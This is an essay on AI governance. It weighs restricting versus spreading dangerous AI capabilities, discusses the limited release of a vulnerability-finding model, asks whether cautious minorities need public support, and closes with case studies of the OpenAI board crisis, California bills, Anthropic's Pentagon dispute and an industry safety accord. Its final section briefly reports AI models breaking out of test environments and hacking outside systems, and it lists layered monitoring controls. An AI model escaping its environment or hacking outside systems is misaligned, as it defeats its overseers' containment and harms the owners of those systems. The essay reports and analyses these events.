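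This would restrict the technology severely but divide the decision among three bodies. Any one of them could halt AI everywhere by refusing to sign, which is useful in an emergency but also gives anyone who wants a halt three bodies to pressure. Requiring only two signatures would make any halt harder, whether mistaken or necessary. Buterin regards the scheme as a stopgap because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

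Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also combine a tight limit with shared control in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose an agreement between states that would halt dangerous advances in AI but leave people free to use current, safe applications.

### The vulnerable world argument

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known reason to think that none of this would be enough. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and none so far has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been black, but they turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Suppose instead that anyone could have made one from a piece of glass, a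 metal object and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would want to kill as many others as possible. Governments couldn't ban glass, and they could punish the bombers only after cities had been destroyed.

Somebody would therefore have to stop every bomber in advance. In a passage that Toner quotes, Bostrom says this would take "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would have to be in place before the invention was made. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. He recognises that such a system could become a tool of tyranny. He claims only that if means of mass destruction were easily available, the world could not survive without this kind of control.

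Buterin accepts much of the condition. He writes that decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. Where defence is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. So he and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether people can make defence easy enough.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how easy it would have to be. Suppose each person with access to a weapon has a one in a million chance of trying to use it in a given year. The expected number of successful attacks that year is the number of people with access, times one in a million, times the share of attempts that get past the defences. The table gives the chance of at least one success in a year.

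| People with access | Every attempt succeeds | 1 in 100 succeeds | 1 in 100,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1% |

When a thousand times as many people have the weapon, the defences must let through only a thousandth of the share of attacks they did before to keep the risk the same. That standard is very demanding for weapons that could end civilisation, but not for frauds and break-ins that people can recover from. The calculation also leaves out the danger from whoever restricts access, and any benefit of access to people other than attackers. The glass bomb has no such benefit, but a model that finds software flaws also helps the people who fix them.

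Toner has three replies to the argument. The first is that if black balls exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway. The second is that people who worry about black balls pay too little attention to how bad their solutions would be if there aren't any. The third is that most dangerous inventions are probably some shade of grey, with a risk that depends on the society around them. Defenders of surveillance will find the first reply resigned, since surveillance is meant to prevent that doom. The third reply is better. Hacking looks like a fairly light grey, because people can repair software and restore data. An engineered virus that spread for weeks before anyone noticed it would be much darker.

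Having many developers also means they may race. Toner cites a 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, which models teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety and concludes that fewer teams and less enmity between them would reduce the danger. This is one reason for merging Western projects. The argument applies to companies training new frontier models, not to people who download old ones. But open publication helps rivals catch up, which leaves a careful leader less time to spend on safety. Spreading the technology can't solve this problem, but a limit that many governments set together could, since every developer would have to obey it.

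### What happened when Anthropic restricted Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix as much as possible in the time before attackers had a similar model. Toner has called such a period an adaptation buffer.

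The partners found flaws very quickly. According to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Repairs elsewhere were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, who had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. It was early, since maintainers normally get 90 days, but Anthropic acknowledged that the low number also reflected how overloaded they already were. Anthropic had yet to tell maintainers about another 827 confirmed serious flaws, so the backlog was set to grow.

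Limiting access therefore gave defenders time, but they didn't have enough people to make full use of it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restriction is no substitute for investment in repairs. Experience with a weaker model that Anthropic did sell to the public also supports their view. Businesses used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. But the backlog is also an argument against wide release. As long as finding flaws is much quicker than fixing them, an attacker with the same model can choose from thousands of unpatched flaws. Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that predicted models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

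Some security specialists doubt that there was much to protect. In *Mythos*, O'Connor and Roccia tell readers that they could already do this kind of work without the new model. That may be true of many individual tasks. But in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

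The limit favoured large, mostly American organisations that Anthropic had chosen. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. MP-IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos*, from an Indian defence institute, describes the result as an asymmetry in access and urges India to secure its own ageing systems. The export controls came ten days after the expansion. Situational Intelligence's *Anthropic Restores Access to Mythos 5 Cybersecurity Model* (2026) reports that when Anthropic restored access to the newer Mythos 5 later that month, it did so only for selected operators of critical infrastructure in the United States.

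The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for the first model of its kind. It objects to making such limits routine, because a few companies and agencies would then decide who may use powerful AI, and because other countries might turn to Chinese models that Washington can't switch off.

There was also some sign of the rivalry that Critch predicted. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China couldn't leave in American hands alone. Anthropic was helping defenders, which is far from a pivotal act, and Zhou's company might well benefit from a Chinese equivalent. Still, his reaction suggests that a foreign rival may see a capability as a threat even when its owner considers it protective.

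How long the limit lasted depends on which rivals count. OpenAI caught up in about three weeks. On 30 April, AISI announced that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). A newer version of Mythos Preview then regained the lead, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts to GPT-5.5's 3, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tests used simulated networks with no active defences, so the scores probably overstate what the models could do to a well-guarded company.

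Chinese developers took longer. In June, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reported that researchers thought Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some bug-finding tasks, but finding a bug is only part of an attack. A month later, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 per cent in a test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). In late October, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models.

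So nearly seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, criminals probably still couldn't download anything as good at complete attacks. That is a useful delay, and close to the 6 to 12 months in which Anthropic expected many other companies to catch up. But by the end of April the protection also depended on OpenAI being careful, and it depends on one more company each time another catches up. The skill is also hard to isolate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks it increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Any company that makes its model better at programming may therefore make it better at hacking too.

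In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals who could show that they qualified, but it still decided who qualified. When it first announced the project, it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. Such a body could spread the decision about access without giving the model to attackers.

### What each side has to show about attack and defence

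People who want to spread AI have to show that it will help defenders more than attackers, and soon enough to matter. For software, they have to show that fixes can keep up with the discovery of flaws, including in hospitals and small firms that update their computers late. They are further from showing this for biology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting dangerous materials and equipment would work against terrorists whether or not they use AI. That is reasonable, but American law still didn't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA in 2026, and a defence that isn't yet in place can't justify releasing a model today.

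Those who want to restrict the technology have to show that the attacks they fear would be severe and hard to recover from, and that a limit would hold long enough for people to prepare. The record of Mythos supports limiting a hacking model for some months. It gives little support to the permanent limit that Bostrom's argument would require, because that limit would have to hold against every future developer as costs fell. Supporters of restriction must also show that whoever enforces the limit is less dangerous than the attackers it keeps out, which depends on what checks the enforcer faces.

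Several governments sharing the decisions could set different rules for different kinds of AI. For example, they could allow wide use of models that fix software and hold back those that help design viruses. They would have to show that they could agree before an attack, since a member able to block a dangerous release could also block a necessary defence.

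## Whether a careful few need public support to keep their position

A limit on dangerous AI lasts only while the people who enforce it keep their position. One practical objection to relying on a competent few is that, without broad political support, they will lose that position or have to abandon their caution before the danger has passed. This objection doesn't depend on whether they have a right to their position, so if it is correct, it matters even to people who don't care about democracy.

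### What a cautious minority depends on

A careful frontier developer needs at least five kinds of backing, and it can lose any of them.

| Backing | What it provides | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Permission to operate, and rules that bind less careful rivals | A legislature repeals the rules, or a court strikes them down |
| Funding | Money for chips, salaries and safety work | Investors sell their shares or replace the directors |
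| Staff | The skill to build and test models | Researchers resign or join a rival |
| Customers | Revenue, which keeps investors patient | They switch to another company's model |
| Tolerance by the state | Freedom from bans, seizure and hostile investigations | Officials issue an order, sometimes with little warning |

Officials running a government project would worry less about customers and more about the president who could dismiss them and the legislators who approved their funding.

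Needing these backers' support restrains a company but doesn't always make it more cautious, because the backers don't all want the same thing. Investors and customers may leave if the company slows down too much, while staff may leave if it doesn't slow down enough. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he thought that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

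A minority almost certainly needs somebody's support to keep its position, but most of its backers are not members of the general public. Whether it also needs the public's support is much less certain, and depends partly on why people go along with those in charge.

### Why people obey

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) gives the classic account of why rulers want to be seen as legitimate. People may obey out of habit, affection, self-interest or shared ideals, but Weber thinks that even together these motives are too unreliable to sustain a system of rule. Rulers normally also need people to believe that they are entitled to command, and Weber observes that every system of authority tries to cultivate this belief. He is describing perceived legitimacy and does not address whether the belief is correct.

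The belief can rest on law, on tradition, or on a leader's seemingly exceptional gifts, which Weber calls charisma. A group that claims the right to decide because it is unusually wise about AI comes closest to relying on charisma. Charismatic leaders tend to lose their authority if they go too long without a success, and a cautious group has difficulty showing success because nobody sees the disasters it prevents.

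Weber distinguishes authority from a company's power over its customers. A big bank that can dictate terms to smaller ones has market power, he says, and it gains authority only if the others obey its orders because they are orders. A laboratory that only sells a good model can therefore rely on its customers' self-interest. But a minority that wants to slow AI down has to get other people to stop doing something profitable, which goes against their self-interest, so it needs either force or their belief that it is entitled to give the order.

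The psychologist Tom Tyler (2006) tested this idea in *Why people obey the law*, first published in 1990. He interviewed about 1,500 people in Chicago about everyday offences such as speeding and shoplifting, and spoke to about half of them again a year later. He concluded that people obey the law mainly because they think it is legitimate, and much less because they fear punishment. In a review of research on policing, Tyler (2015) found that perceived legitimacy influences compliance at least as much as the perceived risk of punishment does.

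Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, explain that relying on threats is expensive because threats work only while somebody is watching. Being watched can also weaken people's own willingness to follow a rule, so the authorities have to watch them even more. People are readier to accept a decision if they had a chance to speak, the decision-maker was neutral and respectful, and they trust its motives. These findings come from laws that apply to millions of people, such as pandemic rules on masks. Threats might work better on frontier developers, because there are few of them and a large training run needs a data centre that inspectors can find. They would work less well on research into cheaper training methods, which is easier to hide.

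In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep reviewed newer studies and still found little evidence that treating people fairly improves their opinion of the law and so makes them obey it more. People who were already law-abiding may simply get on better with the police.

The political scientist Margaret Levi studied costlier kinds of obedience, such as paying taxes and volunteering for war. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, calls a government trustworthy if it keeps its promises, acts fairly and delivers what people need. It is legitimate in people's eyes only if they also accept the justification for who holds power and what they do with it. She expects people to respond in three ways:

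- If they think a government is neither trustworthy nor legitimate, they comply only under coercion.
- If they think it is trustworthy but not legitimate, they comply as long as they believe it will make everyone else comply too.
- If they think it is both, they comply without coercion and without any assurance about other people.

In the two world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers and French-speaking Canadians resisted. French speakers distrusted the federal government because it had broken promises about bilingual education and they had good reason to fear that officers would give orders only in English. They also rejected the government's justification for conscription, because they believed conscription was justified only if Canada were invaded.

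A careful laboratory with an excellent record might reach the middle position on Levi's list. Its rivals would believe its warnings and might slow down if they were sure that everyone else would. A company can't give them that assurance, but a government could by punishing those who cheated. In *Legitimating beliefs*, Levi and Sacks (2009) found support in African surveys for the idea that effective and fair governments need less monitoring and punishment to get compliance. But Levi suspects that people come to accept a justification for power only through open argument, especially when they are founding an institution. A group that settles the rules in private misses this chance to win acceptance, even if the rules are good.

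### Five backers over three years

A position that needs several kinds of backing at once can be fragile. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company needs all five kinds and each has a 90 per cent chance of lasting through any given year. If they are independent, the chance that all five last one year is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. The chance that they all last three years is 0.9 to the fifteenth power, or about 21 per cent.

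The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the backers act independently. A scandal or a recession could drive away investors, customers and politicians at once. The table compares independent backers with the opposite extreme, in which all five stay or leave together.

| After three years | Independent backers | Backers who move together |
|---|---|---|
| All five remain | 21% | 73% |
| At least four remain | 59% | 73% |
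| None remain | 0.15% | 27% |

A company that needs all five backers is much better off if they tend to stay or leave together, for the same reason that a common cause helped with the eight conditions in Google's safety plan. But if it could survive on one or two, it would be far safer with independent backers, who rarely all leave at once.

Real backers probably fall between these extremes, and they also react to one another. Levi's taxpayers comply partly because others do, and an investor may keep shares because the engineers are staying. If, after the first departure, each remaining backer's chance of staying another year fell from 90 to 70 per cent, the chance that all four stayed would fall from 66 to 24 per cent. But if the company could replace half of the backers it lost before their absence did damage, each kind of backing would have a 95 per cent chance of lasting the year, and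 the chance of keeping all five for three years would rise to 46 per cent.

A lack of past opposition is also a poor guide to these probabilities. Levi cites the economist Timur Kuran, whose work suggests that nobody can tell how legitimate people consider a regime until they are overthrowing it. Before then, people with doubts keep them private because everyone else seems content. Officials and employees who have doubts about an AI company may also stay quiet until somebody else speaks up.

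### Taking the argument to the public

MIRI once hoped that a small group of researchers could solve the alignment problem, but it now tries to persuade governments and the public. It set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to alignment in about 2003. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), gives two reasons for the shift to persuasion. MIRI had lost most of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and in 2023 the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than it had expected.

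MIRI therefore put policy and communication ahead of research. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states that its objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. If governments weren't ready for that, Bourgon wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project later. He thought even this was very unlikely to work, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. In a note to Bourgon's update, one colleague disagreed and expected more from influencing decision-makers inside laboratories and building a scientific consensus.

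In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but added that it was too early to tell whether they would act. By late 2026 MIRI was saying that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing Coxon's resignation, calls for a slowdown from chief executives and employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. Most of these developments came from inside AI companies or from accidents, so it is hard to say how much MIRI's campaign contributed.

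In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organised the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in" (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from both left and right.

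A competent minority might meet the first condition by itself, if its methods were good enough to convince other scientists, but it could meet the second only by winning over people who don't share its expertise. The statement doesn't specify how much buy-in would be enough, whose it would be or how to measure it. It also concerns permission to build superintelligence, so it is closer to a demand for consent than to a prediction that a company without public support would lose its position.

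*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that people broadly favour strong regulation of AI but rank the issue low beside their other concerns. It argues that when voters aren't paying attention, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions, and in the United States that currently favours the technology lobby. So careful experts who keep the subject out of public debate may be leaving policy to lobbyists with far more money.

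### The case for working quietly

Many people who want careful AI policy think publicity would make it worse. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, makes the fullest case in *Seductive Salience*. Leicht argues that once an issue becomes prominent, politicians use it in disputes they were already having. Opponents of big business present AI as an example of corporate greed, and voters may blame AI for unemployment that has other causes. Support for a policy then rises and falls with the economy, whatever the policy's merits.

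This is most harmful when a rule has to be precise. Leicht thinks crude limits on frontier models could push companies to use their best systems only internally, where the public has less influence over them. He thinks treaties are also at risk, because negotiators need room to compromise. His cautionary example is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. AI safety advocates had helped interest them in the subject, but Leicht considers the bill so incoherent that even its would-be supporters defend it only as a way of sending a message.

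Leicht thinks publicity works better for blocking proposals. Artists in Nashville and people worried about extinction could unite against Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to stop American states from regulating AI, though they disagreed about what should happen instead. Leicht also accepts that some policies are impossible without public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs.

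He admits that the democratic objection to his position keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives may try to work out a solution during their term, and the public can then judge their record. This defends secrecy among officials better than secrecy among companies, whose leaders never face an election. His plan also relies on the threat of publicity, because he tells companies to compromise now or face angrier regulators later. That threat would be less credible if everyone followed his advice and kept the subject quiet.

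Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits quiet work with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act, and Britain's AI Security Institute. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Few voters had followed either measure closely enough to defend it.

Evidence from drug regulation supports both sides. In *Silent Regulators and Noisy Firms*, Onoda and Benoît studied drug regulators in France, Japan and Britain, using about 150 interviews and data on public attention. They report that expert agencies could resist the industry while few people were watching. Companies that couldn't out-argue the experts therefore had a reason to make the issue public. Once they did, agencies that had been well insulated from business were more vulnerable to political interference than less insulated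 ones.

Quiet is useful to experts, but they can't count on it. In August 2025 a network of political committees with more than $100 million, whose backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, began to support candidates who favoured the AI industry and oppose those who didn't. A small group with no public allies could lose to an opponent like that, however good its arguments were.

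Campaigners worry about polarisation too. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which wants to stop AGI development, told Transformer that climate change had become a partisan issue in the United States and that AI must avoid the same fate "at all costs". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, thinks this fear is more reasonable than the belief that ordinary people can't understand AI. A few leaders can slow polarisation by seeking allies in both parties, but as a movement grows it will attract people they can't control.

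### What happened with the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good test because both sides can cite it as support. Under this treaty, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam.

The CFC story at first supports the public campaigners. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. After the American press reported the warning, many shoppers stopped buying spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. The ban was crude because it covered one visible product but not refrigerators or foam, and CFC use later grew again. But it put American manufacturers under a restriction that many foreign competitors didn't face, which gave them a reason to prefer an international rule.

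Public interest then faded, and the experts negotiated for several years with little public attention. They produced the Vienna Convention of March 1985, in which governments promised to cooperate on research but did not commit to cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and a treaty with binding cuts followed in just over two years. The hole was one reason for the treaty. Another was that the chemical industry had begun to accept limits and expected to find substitutes. But the experts had not secured binding cuts in their years of negotiation before the hole was reported.

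The treaty's design supports Leicht. Diplomats and scientists worked out the details largely in small meetings. They restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join, and they set up expert panels to review the evidence. Governments can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without ratifying it again. That clause let the rules keep up with the science, and a mass movement would hardly have demanded it. In 2018 scientists detected unexpected emissions of a banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

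On this evidence, experts may need broad support mainly at the few moments when governments have to accept a costly rule. Once the rule is law and companies have invested in complying, specialists can run it with little public attention. A careful minority in AI has a harder task. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of the revenue of DuPont, the largest producer, and it could sell the substitutes. Frontier developers would be limiting their main product, which governments also regard as a source of military power. The careful minority would probably need strong support for longer, and might have to win it before any event as easy to understand as a hole in the ozone layer.

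### If the few no longer need anyone

A careful minority's need for support weakens it, but also protects everyone else. If a company's leaders become reckless or tyrannical, engineers can stop them by resigning, and officials can stop them by cutting off the company's chips.

Weber describes a ruler who can drop even the pretence of legitimacy because the subjects are helpless and the staff share the ruler's interests, as a palace guard might. Such a ruler still depends on the guard, but advanced AI could remove that dependence too, by doing the work of staff and soldiers who might otherwise refuse orders.

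In the example with five backers, a company's position becomes more secure with each backer it can do without, but there is also one fewer backer who could stop it. If the company's own AI replaced the staff and earned enough to replace the investors, the company would need only three backers, and its chance of keeping them all for three years would rise from 21 to 39 per cent. If it needed only one, the chance would be 73 per cent.

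The practical argument for seeking public support weakens as the danger from the few grows. A company that consults the public because it needs allies would lose that reason once it could manage without them. Laws and outside controls might still bind it, but only if others had put them in place while it still needed their help.

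## What happened when small groups tried to hold a cautious line

Between 2023 and 2026, several small groups in the United States tried to make AI development more cautious or to limit how others used AI. In five cases, it is fairly clear who backed the group and what happened when somebody powerful objected.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, and investors had no vote on who ran the company. On Friday 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The four were Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo of Quora, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. They announced that Altman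 "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

The directors had the legal power to do this but little other backing. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news only shortly before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned. Many employees liked Altman, but they also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without him.

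Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The episode ended so quickly that Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, calls it "The Blip".

Public opinion had very little effect on the result. Even if most Americans had sided with the directors, the engineers could still have left for Microsoft, which had the computing power to put them back to work immediately. The board lacked political support, in the sense used earlier, because staff and funders had turned against it. Nobody had asked the public to consent to either side's plans.

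It is also unclear how far the directors were defending caution. The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm blamed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about several things, including the company's safety processes. If so, safety was part of the dispute, but the directors weren't trying to stop a particular model.

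The episode also doesn't prove that a board can never win such a fight. This one gave its largest investor and its staff no time to prepare, wouldn't explain itself, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. A board that published its reasons and chose a successor the engineers respected might have kept enough of them to survive.

### California's two attempts at a law

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Independent auditors would have checked their compliance, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

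The bill had more support than OpenAI's directors had. Both houses of the legislature passed it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, as did Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors, and Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In three polls of Californians by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, support ranged from 59 to 70 per cent. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill.

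Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and that it could give the public false confidence while smaller models caused harm. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it didn't try, and it hadn't overridden a governor in more than four decades.

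Wiener came back the next year with SB 53, which drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto. The law mainly requires disclosure and incident reporting, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no general duty to prevent catastrophes, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory outside audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, the industry's opposition was milder, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

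The veto shows that favourable polls aren't enough when one official has the last word. It doesn't show that public support is useless, because the polls are hard to interpret. A survey for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and described it much less favourably, found only 28 per cent in favour. Most respondents had probably heard little about the bill before a pollster described it, and Newsom could reasonably doubt that they would remember his veto at an election. A smaller group who cared a great deal might have worried him more.

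SB 53's success also has several possible explanations: the bill asked for less, had the support of the expert report, and came after another year of AI progress. Nobody can say which made the difference. Congress can still override the law. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei recalls fighting a 2025 attempt to block state regulation of AI without replacing it with federal rules.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

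In the dispute with the Pentagon, the government was the one demanding that a company drop its limits. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the appeals court's opinion:

- In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon as Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.
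- On 24 February he met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th.
- On 3 March he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk.
- On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. A federal court in California sided with the company over one designation. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which the government had made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude by officials or contractors in the department's systems was a national-security risk.

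On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though, and Anthropic could still lose at a rehearing.

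Much of the argument was about who had the right to decide. The government's case starts from the fact that voters chose the president, who chose Hegseth, and the Senate confirmed him, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. On this view, a private company that can choose which lawful operations the military may carry out is making defence policy. Eastman (2026), writing for a conservative legal blog in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, takes the ruling to mean that the Pentagon needn't depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The majority also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A company that can change how its model behaves might do so at a bad moment.

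Anthropic replies in its petition that the ruling gives one official, the secretary, "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with the California court's decision. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that American firms could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

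The Pentagon is entitled to buy AI from another company, and a company is entitled to turn down a contract. Anthropic's two bans covered only its own product, so they didn't limit what the military could do with other models. The hard question is what the government may do to a supplier that refuses. Hegseth's electoral mandate doesn't settle this, because members of Congress have a mandate too, and if they required a hearing before a supplier could be excluded, he had no democratic authority to skip it.

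Anthropic kept its two bans but lost a customer and perhaps others. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. Investors were less worried. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market flotation raised a record $81 billion in November, eight weeks after the ruling.

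A company with less revenue might have had to give in, so the case doesn't show that any developer can defy a government and prosper. The refusal also may not have protected anyone from surveillance, because the Pentagon can use a different model and only a law could bind every supplier and agency.

### Six companies promise to police themselves

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei signed an agreement with President Trump at the White House. The other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The accord's name uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

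Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies building frontier models are supposed to have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into outside systems.
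2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the faults it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

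The promise about outside systems followed a summer in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, so a company can skip an audit without breaking any rule. Lying about an audit might violate existing laws against deceiving customers or investors. Trump called the accord morally binding and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

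The four layers also depend on executives who listen. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second layer would produce more such warnings, and the fourth would pass them to directors. But in 2023, OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive and couldn't prevent his return.

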